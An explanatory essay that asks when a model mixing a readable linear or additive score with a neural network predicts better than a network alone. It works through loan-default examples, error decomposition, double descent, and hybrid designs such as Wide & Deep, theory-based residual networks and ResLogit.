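# When a partly linear model beats a fully flexible neural network: limited data, limited training and interpretability

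## The claim and the terms it uses

A partly linear model predicts an outcome by adding two scores, a weighted sum that a person can read and the output of a neural network. A neural network alone can represent every relationship that a weighted sum can, and many more. The argument for including the weighted sum is that it may improve predictions when examples are few and training is short, and that people can use it to explain decisions they are responsible for.

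A lender has records of 3,000 past loans, 300 of which ended in default. The records list five attributes for each borrower: income, existing debt, years in the current job, age of the oldest bank account and size of the loan. The lender wants to estimate each new applicant's probability of default and is considering two models. The first is a linear score, which assigns points for each attribute and adds them up, and is simple enough to fit on a card. The second is a neural network, which processes the same attributes through layers of arithmetic with more than a thousand adjustable numbers, so nobody can follow by eye how it reaches a result. Whichever model the lender picks, it has to give refused applicants a reason. In *Combining white box models, black box machines and human interventions*, a study of short-term lending, Gadzinski and Castello (2022) note that opaque models have sometimes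 led to unwanted outcomes and that transparency is no longer optional in many domains.

A clinic trying to flag older patients at risk of depression from a few thousand patient records faces the same choice. In this case, the explanation is for the physician. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *An interpretable machine learning framework for modelling human decision behavior*, say that physicians will trust and use a prediction only if they understand how the model arrives at it.

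### From a weighted sum to a neural network

Both models contain adjustable numbers, and training means choosing values for them that fit past cases. To estimate how well a model will predict for new applicants, the analyst sets some records aside before training. Of the 3,000 loans, 2,400 might serve as training data and 600 as held-out data. Accuracy on the training data is a poor guide because the analyst tuned the model on those records. If by chance every borrower in the training data with exactly seven years in the job defaulted, a flexible enough model will fit that pattern and overestimate the risk of default for the next such applicant. Overfitting means fitting the training data more closely but other data less well. A claim that one model predicts better than another therefore refers to predictions on held-out data.

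Linear regression multiplies each attribute by a coefficient and adds the products to a constant:

s = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₅x₅

Training picks the coefficients that minimize the average squared gap between the score s and the recorded outcome. With a yes-or-no outcome such as default, s can fall below 0 or rise above 1, so logistic regression passes it through the sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which turns any score into a probability. A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a score of −2.2 gives about 10%. The coefficients have the same meaning for every applicant, because anything that adds 0.7 to the score roughly doubles the odds of default.

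A straight line will not suit every attribute. Debt of up to a fifth of income may make no difference to default, while each step beyond that makes default likelier. An additive model allows for this by giving every attribute its own curve and summing the heights of the curves:

F(x) = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + v₅(x₅)

The linear model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Guo and colleagues use polynomials, such as v(x) = p₁x + p₂x² + p₃x³. The "linear part" of a mixed model can contain these curves because "linear" refers to the coefficients, and the score is still a weighted sum of fixed quantities (the attribute, its square and its cube). An additive model cannot express an interaction, where the effect of one attribute depends on the level of another. Even if a large loan is dangerous for a borrower on a low income and harmless for one on a high income, an additive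 score must add the same amount for the loan in both cases.

A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a simple neural network that can express interactions. Its first layer computes a few dozen different weighted sums of the attributes and puts each through an activation function, commonly the rectifier max(0, s), which replaces negative values with zero. The next layer takes weighted sums of those results and applies the activation function again, and a last weighted sum produces a single score. The activation function must be nonlinear for the network to express interactions, because Guo and colleagues prove that with linear activations the network reduces to an additive model. With rectifiers and enough units, an MLP can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired.

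That flexibility requires many parameters. With five attributes and two hidden layers of 32 units, an MLP has 1,281, compared with 6 for logistic regression and 16 for an additive model with cubic curves. Training starts with random parameter values and repeatedly adjusts them all slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The result depends on how many steps the analyst allows as well as the number of records.

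### Two measures of a good prediction

AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen defaulter above a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. If the 600 held-out loans include 60 defaults, there are 60 × 540 = 32,400 ways to pair a defaulted loan with a repaid one, and the AUC is the share of these pairs that the model puts in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

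Log loss, also known as cross-entropy, scores the predicted probabilities themselves. The penalty for each loan is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual outcome, and log loss is the average penalty. For a borrower with a predicted default risk of 10%, the penalty is 0.11 if they repay and 2.3 if they default. If the predicted risk had been 1%, the penalty for a default would have been 4.6, because log loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

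AUC and log loss can disagree. Halving every predicted probability changes the log loss but not the AUC, because the applicants stay in the same order. A lender needs the order to choose the best 500 applicants, and the probabilities to set interest rates by risk. Guo and colleagues compare their models by AUC but train them on a third measure, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the 0-or-1 outcome.

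### Decision aiding and its curves

The argument for mixing a readable part with a network comes from multiple criteria decision aiding, a branch of operational research that helps people choose among, rank or sort options that differ on several conflicting attributes. Its practitioners like to have one curve per attribute, called a value function, because a decision maker can see how much each level of the attribute adds to or takes from an option's score, and object if the curve looks wrong. *Preference Construction* (2025), a paper on how to question decision makers efficiently, describes the sum of these value functions as the field's most widely used model of preference.

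Hüllermeier and Słowiński (2024), in *Preference learning and multiple criteria decision aiding*, explain that decision aiding uses models to help decision makers work out what is important to them, rather than assuming that their preferences already exist for a model to discover. Asking decision makers directly for weights works poorly, since few people can say how much more of one attribute would make up for a loss on another, let alone give a rate that holds over the whole scale. People are more confident making decisions than explaining them, so the analyst collects judgements on whole cases (this applicant before that one, this patient in the high-risk class) and finds value functions that reproduce them. In the UTA method of 1982, the decision maker compares pairs of familiar options, and a linear program then finds the values of these functions at a few breakpoints. Decision makers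 can check whether the result represents their preferences faithfully, which Hüllermeier and Słowiński count as a reason for confidence in the final recommendation.

Zhou, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *On the choice of loss function in preference disaggregation*, list applications of these methods that include assessing the default risk of individuals and companies and sorting heart patients by how closely they need watching. The datasets are often tiny by machine learning standards. One test that Zhou and colleagues report fits value functions for five attributes to 20 universities sorted into four categories. *CHOQOLATE* (2026), a paper that brings tools from decision aiding into neural networks, describes the field as the study of transparent models for high-stakes settings in which a human makes the final decision.

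Summing separate curves assumes that the attributes do not interact, which is known as preference independence. Most of the methods also require each curve to only rise or only fall. Guo's 2021 doctoral thesis, *Research on Preference Disaggregation Based Multiple Criteria Decision Analysis Methods*, gives financial indicators as a case where both assumptions can fail. Guo and colleagues use the example of a firm's ratio of cash to total assets, which may be a bad sign when it is either very low or very high.

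Decision analysts could already model interactions between attributes with the Choquet integral, a formula that gives weights to groups of attributes as well as to single ones. Guo and colleagues object that this makes it hard for a decision maker to see what any one attribute contributes. They propose keeping the curves and modeling the interactions with a neural network.

### The argument in five premises

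In the notation used from here on, the proposal is

P(default) = σ((1 − λ) · L(x) + λ · N(x))

where L is the linear part, N is the nonlinear part (an MLP), and λ is the mixing weight, a number from 0 to 1. At λ = 0 only the additive model remains. At λ = 1 only the network does, and the model is a fully flexible network, with all the inputs and no imposed structure. Guo and colleagues write α for 1 − λ, so an α of 1 in their paper is the purely additive case. The argument for a value in between runs as follows.

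1. A flexible class of models contains the simple one. Two rectifier units are enough for a network to reproduce any weighted sum s, since max(0, s) − max(0, −s) = s. Guo and colleagues feed their network the same powers of the attributes that the linear part receives, so the point covers their curves too. With unlimited data and unlimited training, the network therefore does at least as well as the simple model.
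2. Real data and real training are limited. The lender has 3,000 loans and no way of getting three million, and somebody has to stop the training at some point.
3. The errors that these limits cause can exceed what flexibility gains. A network that could in principle represent the true pattern of default may, after training on 2,400 loans, predict worse than a card with six numbers on it.
4. A weighted mix can sit at a better point between the extremes. Part of the score comes from a model with few numbers to get wrong, and the network supplies some of what that model cannot express.
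5. The linear part of the mix stays readable. A loan officer can still inspect a curve for each attribute, spot one that makes no sense, and bring to bear what the trade already knows about borrowers.

The conclusion is that decision support should often prefer the mix to a network alone.

Guo and colleagues do not number their premises, but the first four appear close together in a short passage about one of their simulations. They grant that an MLP can in theory capture any pattern, given very large numbers of samples and training iterations, but note that in practice people often lack the data or computing time to reach the best network. Their simulation used 31,125 data points and 250 iterations, and the network alone did not always perform best. From this they infer that in managerial practice "a full complexity model is usually not the best one", and they recommend letting the training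 procedure set the mixing weight, so that nobody fits a very complex model to simple data or a simple one to complex data. Premise 5 is the motive for the whole paper. By interpretability, Guo and colleagues mean the capacity to produce value functions, which is one of several meanings of the word.

The journal version, *A hybrid machine learning framework for analyzing human decision-making through learning preferences*, appeared in 2021 in *Omega*, a management science journal. It added Daniel Dajun Zeng as a fifth author and replaced "interpretable" in the title with "hybrid". Guo's thesis, from the same year, describes two such hybrids, one built on polynomial curves and the other on piecewise linear ones. Others have since combined machine learning with decision aiding in different ways. Li, Zhang and Pedrycz (2025), also in *Omega*, report models for sorting problems that perform comparably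 to an MLP and beat the other baselines on most data sets.

Premises 2 to 4 amount to the predictive claim that the mix will be more accurate on new cases when data and training are limited. This claim is demanding because the mix has to beat both the network and the linear model. If it doesn't beat the linear model, the lender might as well use the card. Premise 5 is the interpretive claim that a person can learn from the linear part how the model treats each attribute.

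Either claim can hold without the other. Suppose the mix has the lowest log loss on the 600 held-out loans, and its linear part shows risk falling steeply with income, but the network also receives income and its output cancels most of that fall. The lender then has a better prediction and a misleading explanation. Or suppose the curves are sound, but the network alone still ranks applicants better, as it did with universities in one of Guo and colleagues' tests. The lender then gives up some accuracy to get the explanation. That may be worthwhile, but under premise 4 the lender would give up little or no accuracy.

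The two claims also need different evidence. Held-out data can show which model predicts better, but not whether a coefficient means what the loan officer thinks it means. *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions* likewise treats predicting decisions and explaining them as separate tasks. It uses computational learning theory to argue that turning a predictive model into an interpretable one of comparable accuracy is sometimes intractable, meaning that no feasible amount of computation would do it. A lender who trains the most accurate network first may therefore be unable to extract the reasons afterwards.

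## Why a model that can fit more may predict worse

The lender's 2,400 training records may be too few to find good values for all of a neural network's parameters. Theorists study this problem by dividing a model's error into parts with different causes. This division supports premise 1 and shows that only one of the two limits in premise 2 matters much to the lender. Premise 3 is true of only some networks.

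### Three sources of error

Let R(f) be the expected loss of a prediction rule f on a new case, where the loss may be squared error or log loss. Even the best possible rule, f\*, has some loss, because one of two borrowers with identical records may default while the other repays. If a group's true risk of default is 10%, no rule can bring the expected squared error for that group below 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A model's excess error is the difference between its expected loss and that of the best possible rule, R(f) − R(f\*).

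Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, trace the excess to three sources. They start from a class of rules that the analyst has chosen, such as all weighted sums of five attributes, or everything an MLP can compute with its 1,281 parameters. Let g be the best rule in that class, gₙ the rule in the class that best fits the n training examples, and g̃ₙ the rule that the computer returns when training stops. Then

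R(g̃ₙ) − R(f\*) = [R(g) − R(f\*)] + [R(gₙ) − R(g)] + [R(g̃ₙ) − R(gₙ)]

The brackets, averaged over random draws of the training data, are the approximation error, the estimation error and the optimization error.

Approximation error arises when the chosen class of models does not include the true rule. If large loans are risky only for borrowers with low incomes, even the best additive score misjudges some applicants, and a million more records would not help. Estimation error arises because the rule that best fits 2,400 past loans differs from the rule that would best fit all future ones. Optimization error arises when training stops before reaching the best fit to the sample.

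Bottou and Bousquet tabulate how the three errors typically move:

| | Larger class | More examples | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | falls | unchanged | unchanged |
| Estimation error | rises | falls | unchanged |
| Optimization error | varies | varies | falls |
| Computing time | rises | rises | rises |

Premise 1 is mostly about approximation error. Since the MLP can reproduce any weighted sum, its approximation error cannot exceed the linear model's. But the premise also assumes that unlimited training finds the best fit. This is true for logistic regression, because every local minimum of its training error is also a global minimum. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2018) describes finding the global minimum for deep networks as intractable, although gradient methods find approximate solutions that work very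 well. So "unlimited training" has to mean training that reaches the best fit, since training forever may not reach it.

Premise 2 includes two limits, data and training, and Bottou and Bousquet distinguish problems by which limit an analyst reaches first. In a small-scale problem, the examples run out first, and the analyst can keep training until the optimization error is negligible. In a large-scale problem, computing time runs out first, and a rough fit to many examples may predict better than an exact fit to a few. The lender has a small-scale problem, because an ordinary laptop can train an MLP of 1,281 parameters on 2,400 records for as long as needed. Guo and colleagues stopped training after 250 iterations in their simulation, but it looks like they could also have trained for longer. For tables of this size, premise 3 therefore has to rest mainly on estimation error.

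The size of that error depends on the class and on n. For models with d coefficients that enter linearly, Bottou and Bousquet give an upper bound proportional to √(d/n). Under better conditions, which can hold for squared loss, they give a bound close to d/n times a logarithm. Under either bound, a model with ten times as many coefficients needs about ten times as many examples for the same guarantee. Bottou and colleagues give a version for any kind of classifier, with the VC dimension in place of d. The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of points that it can label correctly whatever the labels are. For a straight line dividing points on a page, it is three. They point out that the number of parameters does not appear in this bound. The two are almost the same in logistic regression, but the number of parameters and the VC dimension can differ greatly in other classes.

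### Bias and variance

Statisticians more often divide squared error in another way. Suppose a thousand lenders each draw 2,400 loans from the same population, train the same kind of model and score the same new applicant, x. Let f̂(x) be the score that one of them gets. Then

E[(y − f̂(x))²] = τ² + (E[f̂(x)] − f\*(x))² + Var[f̂(x)]

where τ² is the variance of the noise in the outcome. Bias is the gap between the lenders' average score and the truth, and it enters the formula squared. Variance is the spread of their scores around that average.

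Approximation error depends only on the class, while bias and variance depend on the whole training procedure, so bias is different from approximation error and variance is different from estimation error. Suppose that all the lenders start an MLP from the same parameter values and stop after zero steps. They all get the same score, so the variance is zero and the bias is probably large. The approximation error is still small, because the class still contains excellent rules. In the three-way split, the extra error is optimization error.

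Randomness in training also adds to variance. Two lenders with the same 2,400 loans will get different networks if they start from different random weights. Neal (2019), in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, measured this part of the variance separately from the part due to the data sample. The formula above is exact only for squared error, the loss Guo and colleagues use to train their models. Log loss needs a different formula, but the three-way split still applies to it unchanged.

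### Five parameters against sixty

A numerical example shows how estimation error can outweigh approximation error. The outcome is a weighted sum of five inputs, plus a nonlinear remainder with variance 0.1 and noise with variance 1. One analyst fits the five coefficients by least squares. Another fits 60 coefficients, five for the inputs and 55 for squares, products and other nonlinear terms that together can reproduce the remainder exactly. All 60 features have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with one another.

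Orthogonality lets the analyst estimate each coefficient separately, as an average over the n examples. With noise of variance 1, each estimate has variance 1/n. An error of size e in one coefficient adds e² to the expected squared error of a prediction, so each estimated coefficient adds 1/n on average, whether or not including it improves the predictions. The linear model estimates five coefficients and leaves out the remainder, which adds 0.1, so its excess error is 0.1 + 5/n. The flexible model includes the remainder but has to estimate sixty coefficients, so its excess error is 60/n.

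| Examples (n) | Linear model, 0.1 + 5/n | Flexible model, 60/n |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.125 | 0.300 |
| 550 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 2,000 | 0.103 | 0.030 |

With 200 examples, the flexible model has more than twice the excess error of the linear model, even though only the flexible model can represent the true function. With 2,000 examples, its excess error is less than a third of the linear model's. Least squares gets the coefficients right on average and finds the best fit exactly, so here the squared bias equals the approximation error (0.1 for the linear model and 0 for the flexible one), and the variance equals the estimation error.

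The two models draw level where the cost of the extra coefficients equals the benefit:

n = (noise variance × number of extra coefficients) / variance of the remainder = 1 × 55 / 0.1 = 550

If the remainder had a variance of 0.01, the flexible model would need 5,500 examples to catch up. If the remainder had a variance of 0.1 but the noise had a variance of 4, the model would need 2,200. A table with 2,000 rows may be large enough for one outcome but too small for a noisier one, so the number of rows alone doesn't determine whether a data set is small.

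The example slightly understates the flexible model's error. In a real sample the features are correlated by chance, so it takes more data to tell their effects apart. If the features follow independent normal distributions, the excess error from estimating p coefficients is p/(n − p − 1) rather than p/n. At n = 200, this correction raises the flexible model's excess error from 0.30 to 0.43 and hardly changes the linear model's. As n falls toward 61, the flexible model's excess error grows without limit.

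Adding the 55 extra terms at reduced weight can beat both models at n = 200. The arithmetic does not carry over directly to a neural network, because the way a network is trained usually makes each parameter add much less estimation error than a least-squares coefficient does. If each of the MLP's 1,281 parameters added as much error as a least-squares coefficient, with the same noise and remainder, the network would need about 12,800 loans to match a five-coefficient score, and a lender with 3,000 loans could rule it out without trying it.

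### What a short training run leaves unlearned

More examples reduce estimation error, while more training steps reduce optimization error. Optimization error can make a model's predictions worse even when the pattern is simple and there are plenty of examples.

For a linear model with squared loss, the training error is a bowl-shaped function of the coefficients, and gradient descent moves down the bowl in steps. The bowl is usually steep in some directions and almost flat in others. The steepest direction limits the step size, because a longer step would overshoot the bottom and climb the far side. In a direction with curvature h, a step of size η leaves a fraction 1 − ηh of the remaining distance to the bottom. If η is 1 divided by the greatest curvature, one step reaches the bottom in the steepest direction, but each step in the flattest direction leaves 1 − 1/κ of the distance, where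 κ, the condition number, is the greatest curvature divided by the least. Bottou and Bousquet therefore state that the number of steps needed to bring the training error within ρ of its minimum is proportional to κ log(1/ρ).

Correlated attributes produce flat directions. Suppose that years in the current job and age of the oldest bank account, both scaled to variance 1, have a correlation of 0.99, and that one raises the risk of default while the other lowers it. The sum of the two varies a great deal between borrowers and the difference hardly varies, so the curvatures are 1.99 and 0.01 and the condition number is 199. Gradient descent takes 138 steps to cover half the distance in the flat direction, and 28% remains after 250 steps. The fit is incomplete even though both the pattern and the model are linear. This makes little difference for most borrowers, whose two attributes nearly match,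 but the predictions go wrong for the few whose attributes differ.

The curves that Guo and colleagues use have the same problem, because an attribute's square and cube rise with the attribute. For an attribute spread evenly between 0 and 1, with all three powers scaled to the same variance, the condition number is about 2,600. In 250 steps, plain gradient descent covers only 9% of the distance in the flattest direction. An analyst who fits only the curves can avoid this by solving for the coefficients directly. When the curves and a network are trained together, the curves may need to train for as long as the network.

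Networks can also be slow to learn because their layers multiply one another. Suppose the outcome equals the input. A linear model has one coefficient, w, and its score is wx. A minimal two-layer network without an activation function has two weights, u and v, and its score is uvx. Training has to bring w, or the product uv, up to 1. With a step size of 0.01, w starts at 0 and gets halfway after 69 steps. If u and v both start at 0.01, they hardly move at first, because the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, and uv takes about 460 steps to get halfway. After 250 steps, the linear model has learned 92% of the pattern and the network less than 2%. A network that can represent a straight line perfectly may therefore fail to produce one in a fixed number of steps. Larger starting weights shorten the delay, as do training methods that adapt the step size to each parameter.

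Stochastic gradient descent bases each step on one example or a small batch, which reduces the computation per step but doesn't remove the problem. In Bottou and Bousquet's analysis, its worst-case number of steps grows with the square of the condition number. Bottou and colleagues agree that its advantage over more elaborate methods shrinks as the condition number grows, and they recommend rescaling the steps according to the local curvature. These results assume a bowl-shaped training error, so they are only a guide for neural networks.

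Stopping early can also improve predictions. In Bottou and Bousquet's definition, the optimization error can be negative, because gₙ fits the training data best but g̃ₙ may predict new cases better. Suppose that in the earlier example, at n = 200, the 55 nonlinear features vary much less than the five inputs, so gradient descent fits the five inputs first. The analyst stops when the five linear coefficients have reached their least-squares values and the other 55 have reached half of theirs. Missing half of the remainder adds a quarter of its variance, or 0.025, to the error. Halving the 55 estimates also quarters their variance, from 0.275 to about 0.069. The five linear coefficients add 0.025, as before. The total is 0.119, compared with 0.125 for the linear model and 0.300 for the 60-coefficient model after full training.

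Early stopping helps only if the useful pattern lies in the directions that gradient descent learns first. If the pattern lies in directions learned later, stopping early discards it and keeps the noise. Analysts usually set aside some of the training records as a validation set and stop when the error on those records no longer falls. Bottou and colleagues treat training time as another control on capacity, comparable to a penalty on large coefficients, though they note that its effect is much harder to analyze mathematically.

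*Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (Montanari and Urbani, 2025) uses methods from statistical physics to follow the error of networks with m hidden units during training. The simulated outcomes depend on one unknown combination of many random inputs, plus noise. At first the network learns this combination, and its errors on training data and new data fall together. The error on new data then stays roughly constant for a long period. Serious overfitting begins only after a training time proportional to m. The network then fits the noise exactly, and in doing so loses the combination it had learned. Widening the network therefore postpones overfitting in this setting, provided that the initial weights are small. The analysis assumes a very large number of inputs, so it gives no stopping time for a lender with five. It does suggest that a short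 training run is not simply a handicap for large networks, since training can end before serious overfitting begins.

### The case against counting parameters

In the least-squares example, every extra parameter made the flexible model worse at n = 200. Large neural networks often behave in the opposite way. Neal measured bias and variance in trained networks of increasing width and found that both fell. Variance fell even when the training set was small. This contradicted a well-known 1992 paper by Geman and colleagues, which held that larger networks have less bias but more variance. Neal argues that textbooks should stop presenting the bias-variance trade-off as universal.

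The best-known form of the puzzle is double descent. As a model gains parameters, its error on new data first falls, then rises to a peak near the point where the model can fit every training example exactly, and then falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. Belkin and colleagues named the effect in 2019. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces it to a 1989 paper and reproduces it with linear models, where it is easier to see what happens.

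With 200 examples and 200 features, in general only one set of coefficients reproduces all 200 outcomes, noise included. It tends to contain very large values that cancel one another only on the training data. With 6,000 features, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit perfectly, and gradient descent that starts from zero converges to the set with the smallest sum of squares. Researchers call this implicit regularization, because training acts as if the loss included a penalty on large coefficients when it doesn't. The fit spreads the noise over thousands of tiny coefficients. If the features and the noise are independent with variance 1, the variance of the predictions is only about 0.03.

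In that example, however, the fit spreads the signal just as thinly and recovers only about a thirtieth of it. Small-norm solutions predict well when the true pattern lies along a few directions in which the features vary strongly, and there are many other directions of weak variation that can absorb the noise. Wilson similarly describes these solutions as relying mainly on the most informative directions. When both conditions hold, a model can fit noisy training data perfectly and still predict well, which theorists call benign overfitting.

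Wilson's broader thesis is that a model can be as flexible as one likes if it has a preference for simple solutions, which he calls a soft inductive bias. He illustrates it with a polynomial:

f(x) = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + … + w₁₅x¹⁵

Training minimizes the misfit plus a penalty, Σ γʲwⱼ² with γ greater than 1, which penalizes higher powers more heavily. If the data lie on a straight line, the model fits a straight line, and it uses higher powers only when lower ones fit poorly. Wilson compared this penalized 15th-order polynomial with an unpenalized one and a second-order polynomial on three regression problems, over a range of training-set sizes. The penalized model did at least as well as both others in every case, including with the smallest samples. If that result holds generally, an analyst with little data does not need to choose a small model.

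A theorem that Wilson relies on shows why the size of the class can drop out. Before seeing the data, the analyst assigns each rule h in a countable list a prior probability P(h), giving more to simple rules. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

expected loss of h ≤ training loss of h + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

The list may be infinitely long, because only the probability of the chosen rule appears in the bound. Suppose the lender's trained network is regular enough to be described in 100 bits, giving it a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. With 2,400 loans and δ = 0.05, its error rate on new loans is then at most 12 percentage points above its error rate on the training data. If describing another network with the same architecture requires listing all 1,281 parameters at 32 bits each, the margin exceeds 200 percentage points and the bound is useless.

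Theorists have also developed bounds that depend on the size of the weights. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews some that hold for networks of any width, as long as a certain product of weight norms stays below a fixed limit. The paper also trains networks of different widths to solve a differential equation on a square. From the narrowest network to the widest, the number of parameters grew by a factor of 785, to about 265,000, far more than the 16,896 points at which the equation was evaluated. The product of norms grew by a factor of only 3.8, and the error fell from 1.34% to 0.10%. The equation had an exact solution and the data contained no noise, so the experiment is weak evidence about loan defaults, but it does show that a parameter count can be a very poor measure of a trained network's complexity.

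### What survives of premise 3

The three-way split still holds because it is an identity, with the three brackets adding up to the excess error for any class and any training method. But it does not follow that a model with more parameters must have more estimation error, and so must predict worse on a small sample. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024), a tutorial, describes the classical strategy as finding a class that keeps both approximation error and estimation error low, and warns that the best fit from too large a class may generalize poorly. The warning comes from an upper bound, so it does not show that such a fit will generalize poorly. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, observes that for some architectures used in practice the bounds are so large that learning ought to be impossible, but adds that this does not prove that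 it is.

Double descent does not prove that bigger models are safer. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that the effect appears when researchers measure complexity by parameter count, and that they should not expect it in models with suitable regularization, including early stopping. It generally does not appear in studies of how language and image models improve with size. A lender who uses such regularization is therefore unlikely to see either the peak or the second descent, and has no reason to add parameters in the hope of getting past the peak. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) distinguishes benign overfitting from two worse kinds. In tempered overfitting, the model gets the pattern roughly right, but fitting the noise clearly hurts its predictions. In catastrophic overfitting,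 it fits the training data perfectly and predicts badly everywhere else. Overfitting to a table with five attributes and a noisy outcome is not guaranteed to be benign.

Training a network well does not remove every disadvantage of its flexibility. Jiao and colleagues show that if the analyst assumes only that the true function is smooth, the expected squared error of a well-chosen network falls in proportion to n^(−2β/(2β+d)), apart from logarithmic factors, where n is the number of examples, d is the number of inputs and β is the smoothness. No other method can guarantee a faster rate for every function of that smoothness. For five inputs and β = 1, which roughly means that the true function has a limited slope, the exponent is −2/7, so halving the error takes 11 times as many examples. If the true function is additive and the analyst knows it, the problem is about as hard as one with a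 single input. The exponent is then −2/3, and halving the error takes 2.8 times as many examples. A linear model of the right form needs twice as many.

These rates show what a lender gains by assuming a simple form, and they don't depend on the parameter count. They describe the worst case over all smooth functions, and a network can learn much faster when its training favors the kind of pattern in the data. Existing theory doesn't establish how often this happens for an ordinary MLP on an ordinary table. The guarantees in Jiao and colleagues' review that cover all three errors at once apply to specially designed networks built from many small networks in parallel, with limits on how far training can move the weights.

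Premise 3 therefore holds as a possibility: a flexible network can lose to a linear score when the outcome is noisy, the linear score misses little, and nothing in the training limits how closely the network fits the data. The number of examples the network needs depends on how many directions in its parameter space the data have to determine, which Wilson measures as effective dimensionality. If good training reduces the lender's MLP to the equivalent of 60 coefficients, it catches up with the linear score in the worked example at 550 loans instead of 12,800. Comparing a partly linear model with a network trained without early stopping or a weight penalty is therefore a weak test of the argument, because part of the partly linear model's advantage may come from limits on fitting that could also have been applied to the network.

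Wilson's objection also leaves room for mixing linear and flexible parts. He opposes hard restrictions, such as forbidding every power above the second, and favors a flexible model that leans toward simple answers. He cites work on residual pathway priors, a method that combines a constrained network with an unconstrained one and favors the constrained part. In those experiments, the combination often matched a fully constrained model when the constraint was exactly true, and did significantly better when the constraint was only approximately true. A readable linear part plus a neural network could express the same kind of preference, if training discourages the network from fitting the linear pattern itself.

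## How linear and nonlinear parts are combined and weighted

A partly linear model's score is (1 − λ) · L(x) + λ · N(x), and according to premise 4, some mixing weight λ between 0 and 1 predicts better than a weight of 0 or 1. This is easy to prove for the earlier example with 60 coefficients if the analyst fits both parts before weighting them. But Guo and others apply the weight while training the network, so the network's output can grow until the weight has no effect.

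### Polynomial curves beside a network

With cubic curves, the lender's five attributes become 15 inputs. Guo and colleagues give these to both parts of the model. The linear part combines the three powers of each attribute into a value function, multiplies each value function by an importance weight and adds up the results. The MLP computes its own score. Gradient descent trains all the parameters together, including the importance weights and λ.

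Guo and colleagues interpret the final λ as a measure of how complex the data are, and they propose using it to choose which model to offer the decision maker. If λ is 0.9 or more, the attributes probably interact strongly, so the analyst offers a network alone. If the decision maker insists on a readable model, the analyst trains a new one with a penalty on large values of λ. If λ is 0.1 or less, the analyst offers a simple additive model and tries a larger network only if the decision maker finds the accuracy too low. Between these limits, the analyst presents the combined model and modifies it on request.

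### Choice theory beside a network

Researchers who study travel have a similar problem. They want to predict whether someone will walk, take the bus or drive, and also to learn how much a higher fare would matter. Their standard models give each alternative k a utility vₖ and convert the utilities into probabilities with the softmax function, which extends the sigmoid to more than two outcomes:

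P(k) = e^(vₖ) / Σⱼ e^(vⱼ)

Wang, Mo and Zhao (2020), in *Theory-based residual neural networks*, point out that most classification networks also end in a softmax, so its inputs can be treated as utilities too. They add a network's utilities, weighted by δ (the same as λ), to those of a choice model, weighted by 1 − δ. In the simplest version, the choice model's utility is a weighted sum of costs, travel times and the traveler's characteristics. Another version uses prospect theory, a formula for choices between gambles that gives extra weight to losses and small probabilities. The last uses a discounting formula for choices between money now and more money later.

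Wang and colleagues fix δ rather than training it, and they train a new model for each of 26 values from 10⁻¹⁰ to 1. The values are spaced roughly logarithmically because δ affects the model through the ratio of the two weights. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the choice model has about 100,000 times the weight of the network.

The two parts can be trained simultaneously or in sequence. In sequential training, the analyst fits the choice model alone, freezes it, and then trains the network to improve the combined prediction. This resembles gradient boosting, where each new model corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Wang and colleagues lean toward sequential training because a network trained alongside the choice model may learn patterns that the choice model could have explained. They also judge the theory by which δ predicts best, and take a small δ to mean that the theory already captures most of what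 drives people's choices.

### Designs without a mixing weight

Google's app store used an earlier design of this kind. *Wide & Deep Learning for Recommender Systems* (Cheng, Koc and colleagues, 2016) adds the log odds from a linear model to those from a network, with no separate λ. The two parts train together but with different optimization methods, and only the linear part has a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero. The linear part was included to memorize specific combinations, such as users who have installed one app and are looking at another, while the network generalized to combinations that had rarely or never occurred. A shortage of data was not the reason for including it, since the system trained on more than 500 billion examples.

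*An interpretable neural network model through piecewise linear approximation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up to the decision-aiding model, also leaves out the mixing weight. It replaces the polynomials with curves made of straight segments and adds the MLP's output directly. The linear part starts at the coefficients of an ordinary linear regression, so that the search begins in a region where the curves make sense, and training penalizes the size of all the parameters.

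Residual networks, which come from image recognition, add a layer's input to its output:

h_new = h + f(h)

This "skip connection" passes the input unchanged to the next layer, so f has to learn only a correction. Wang and colleagues took the word "residual" in their title from this design. The coefficients of their choice model have economic meanings, whereas the numbers carried by a plain skip connection may mean nothing to a person.

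*ResLogit* (Wong and Farooq, 2019) adds skip connections to a choice model. Each alternative's utility is a weighted sum of its attributes plus a correction from a stack of residual layers, again with no mixing weight. The layers receive only the utilities, not the costs and times used to calculate them. With five ways to travel, each layer is a 5 × 5 table of parameters describing how the utility of one alternative affects the appeal of another. If all the parameters in these tables are zero, every alternative gets the same correction, which cancels in the softmax and leaves an ordinary choice model.

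A standard puzzle shows what the correction is for. A traveler is indifferent between a car and a bus and chooses each half the time. The bus company then paints half its buses red and half blue. An ordinary choice model treats red and blue buses as separate alternatives and gives the car and each color of bus a probability of one third, although the paint should not affect how often the traveler drives. Wong and Farooq set the parameters by hand and obtain 47% for the car and about 27% for each color of bus.

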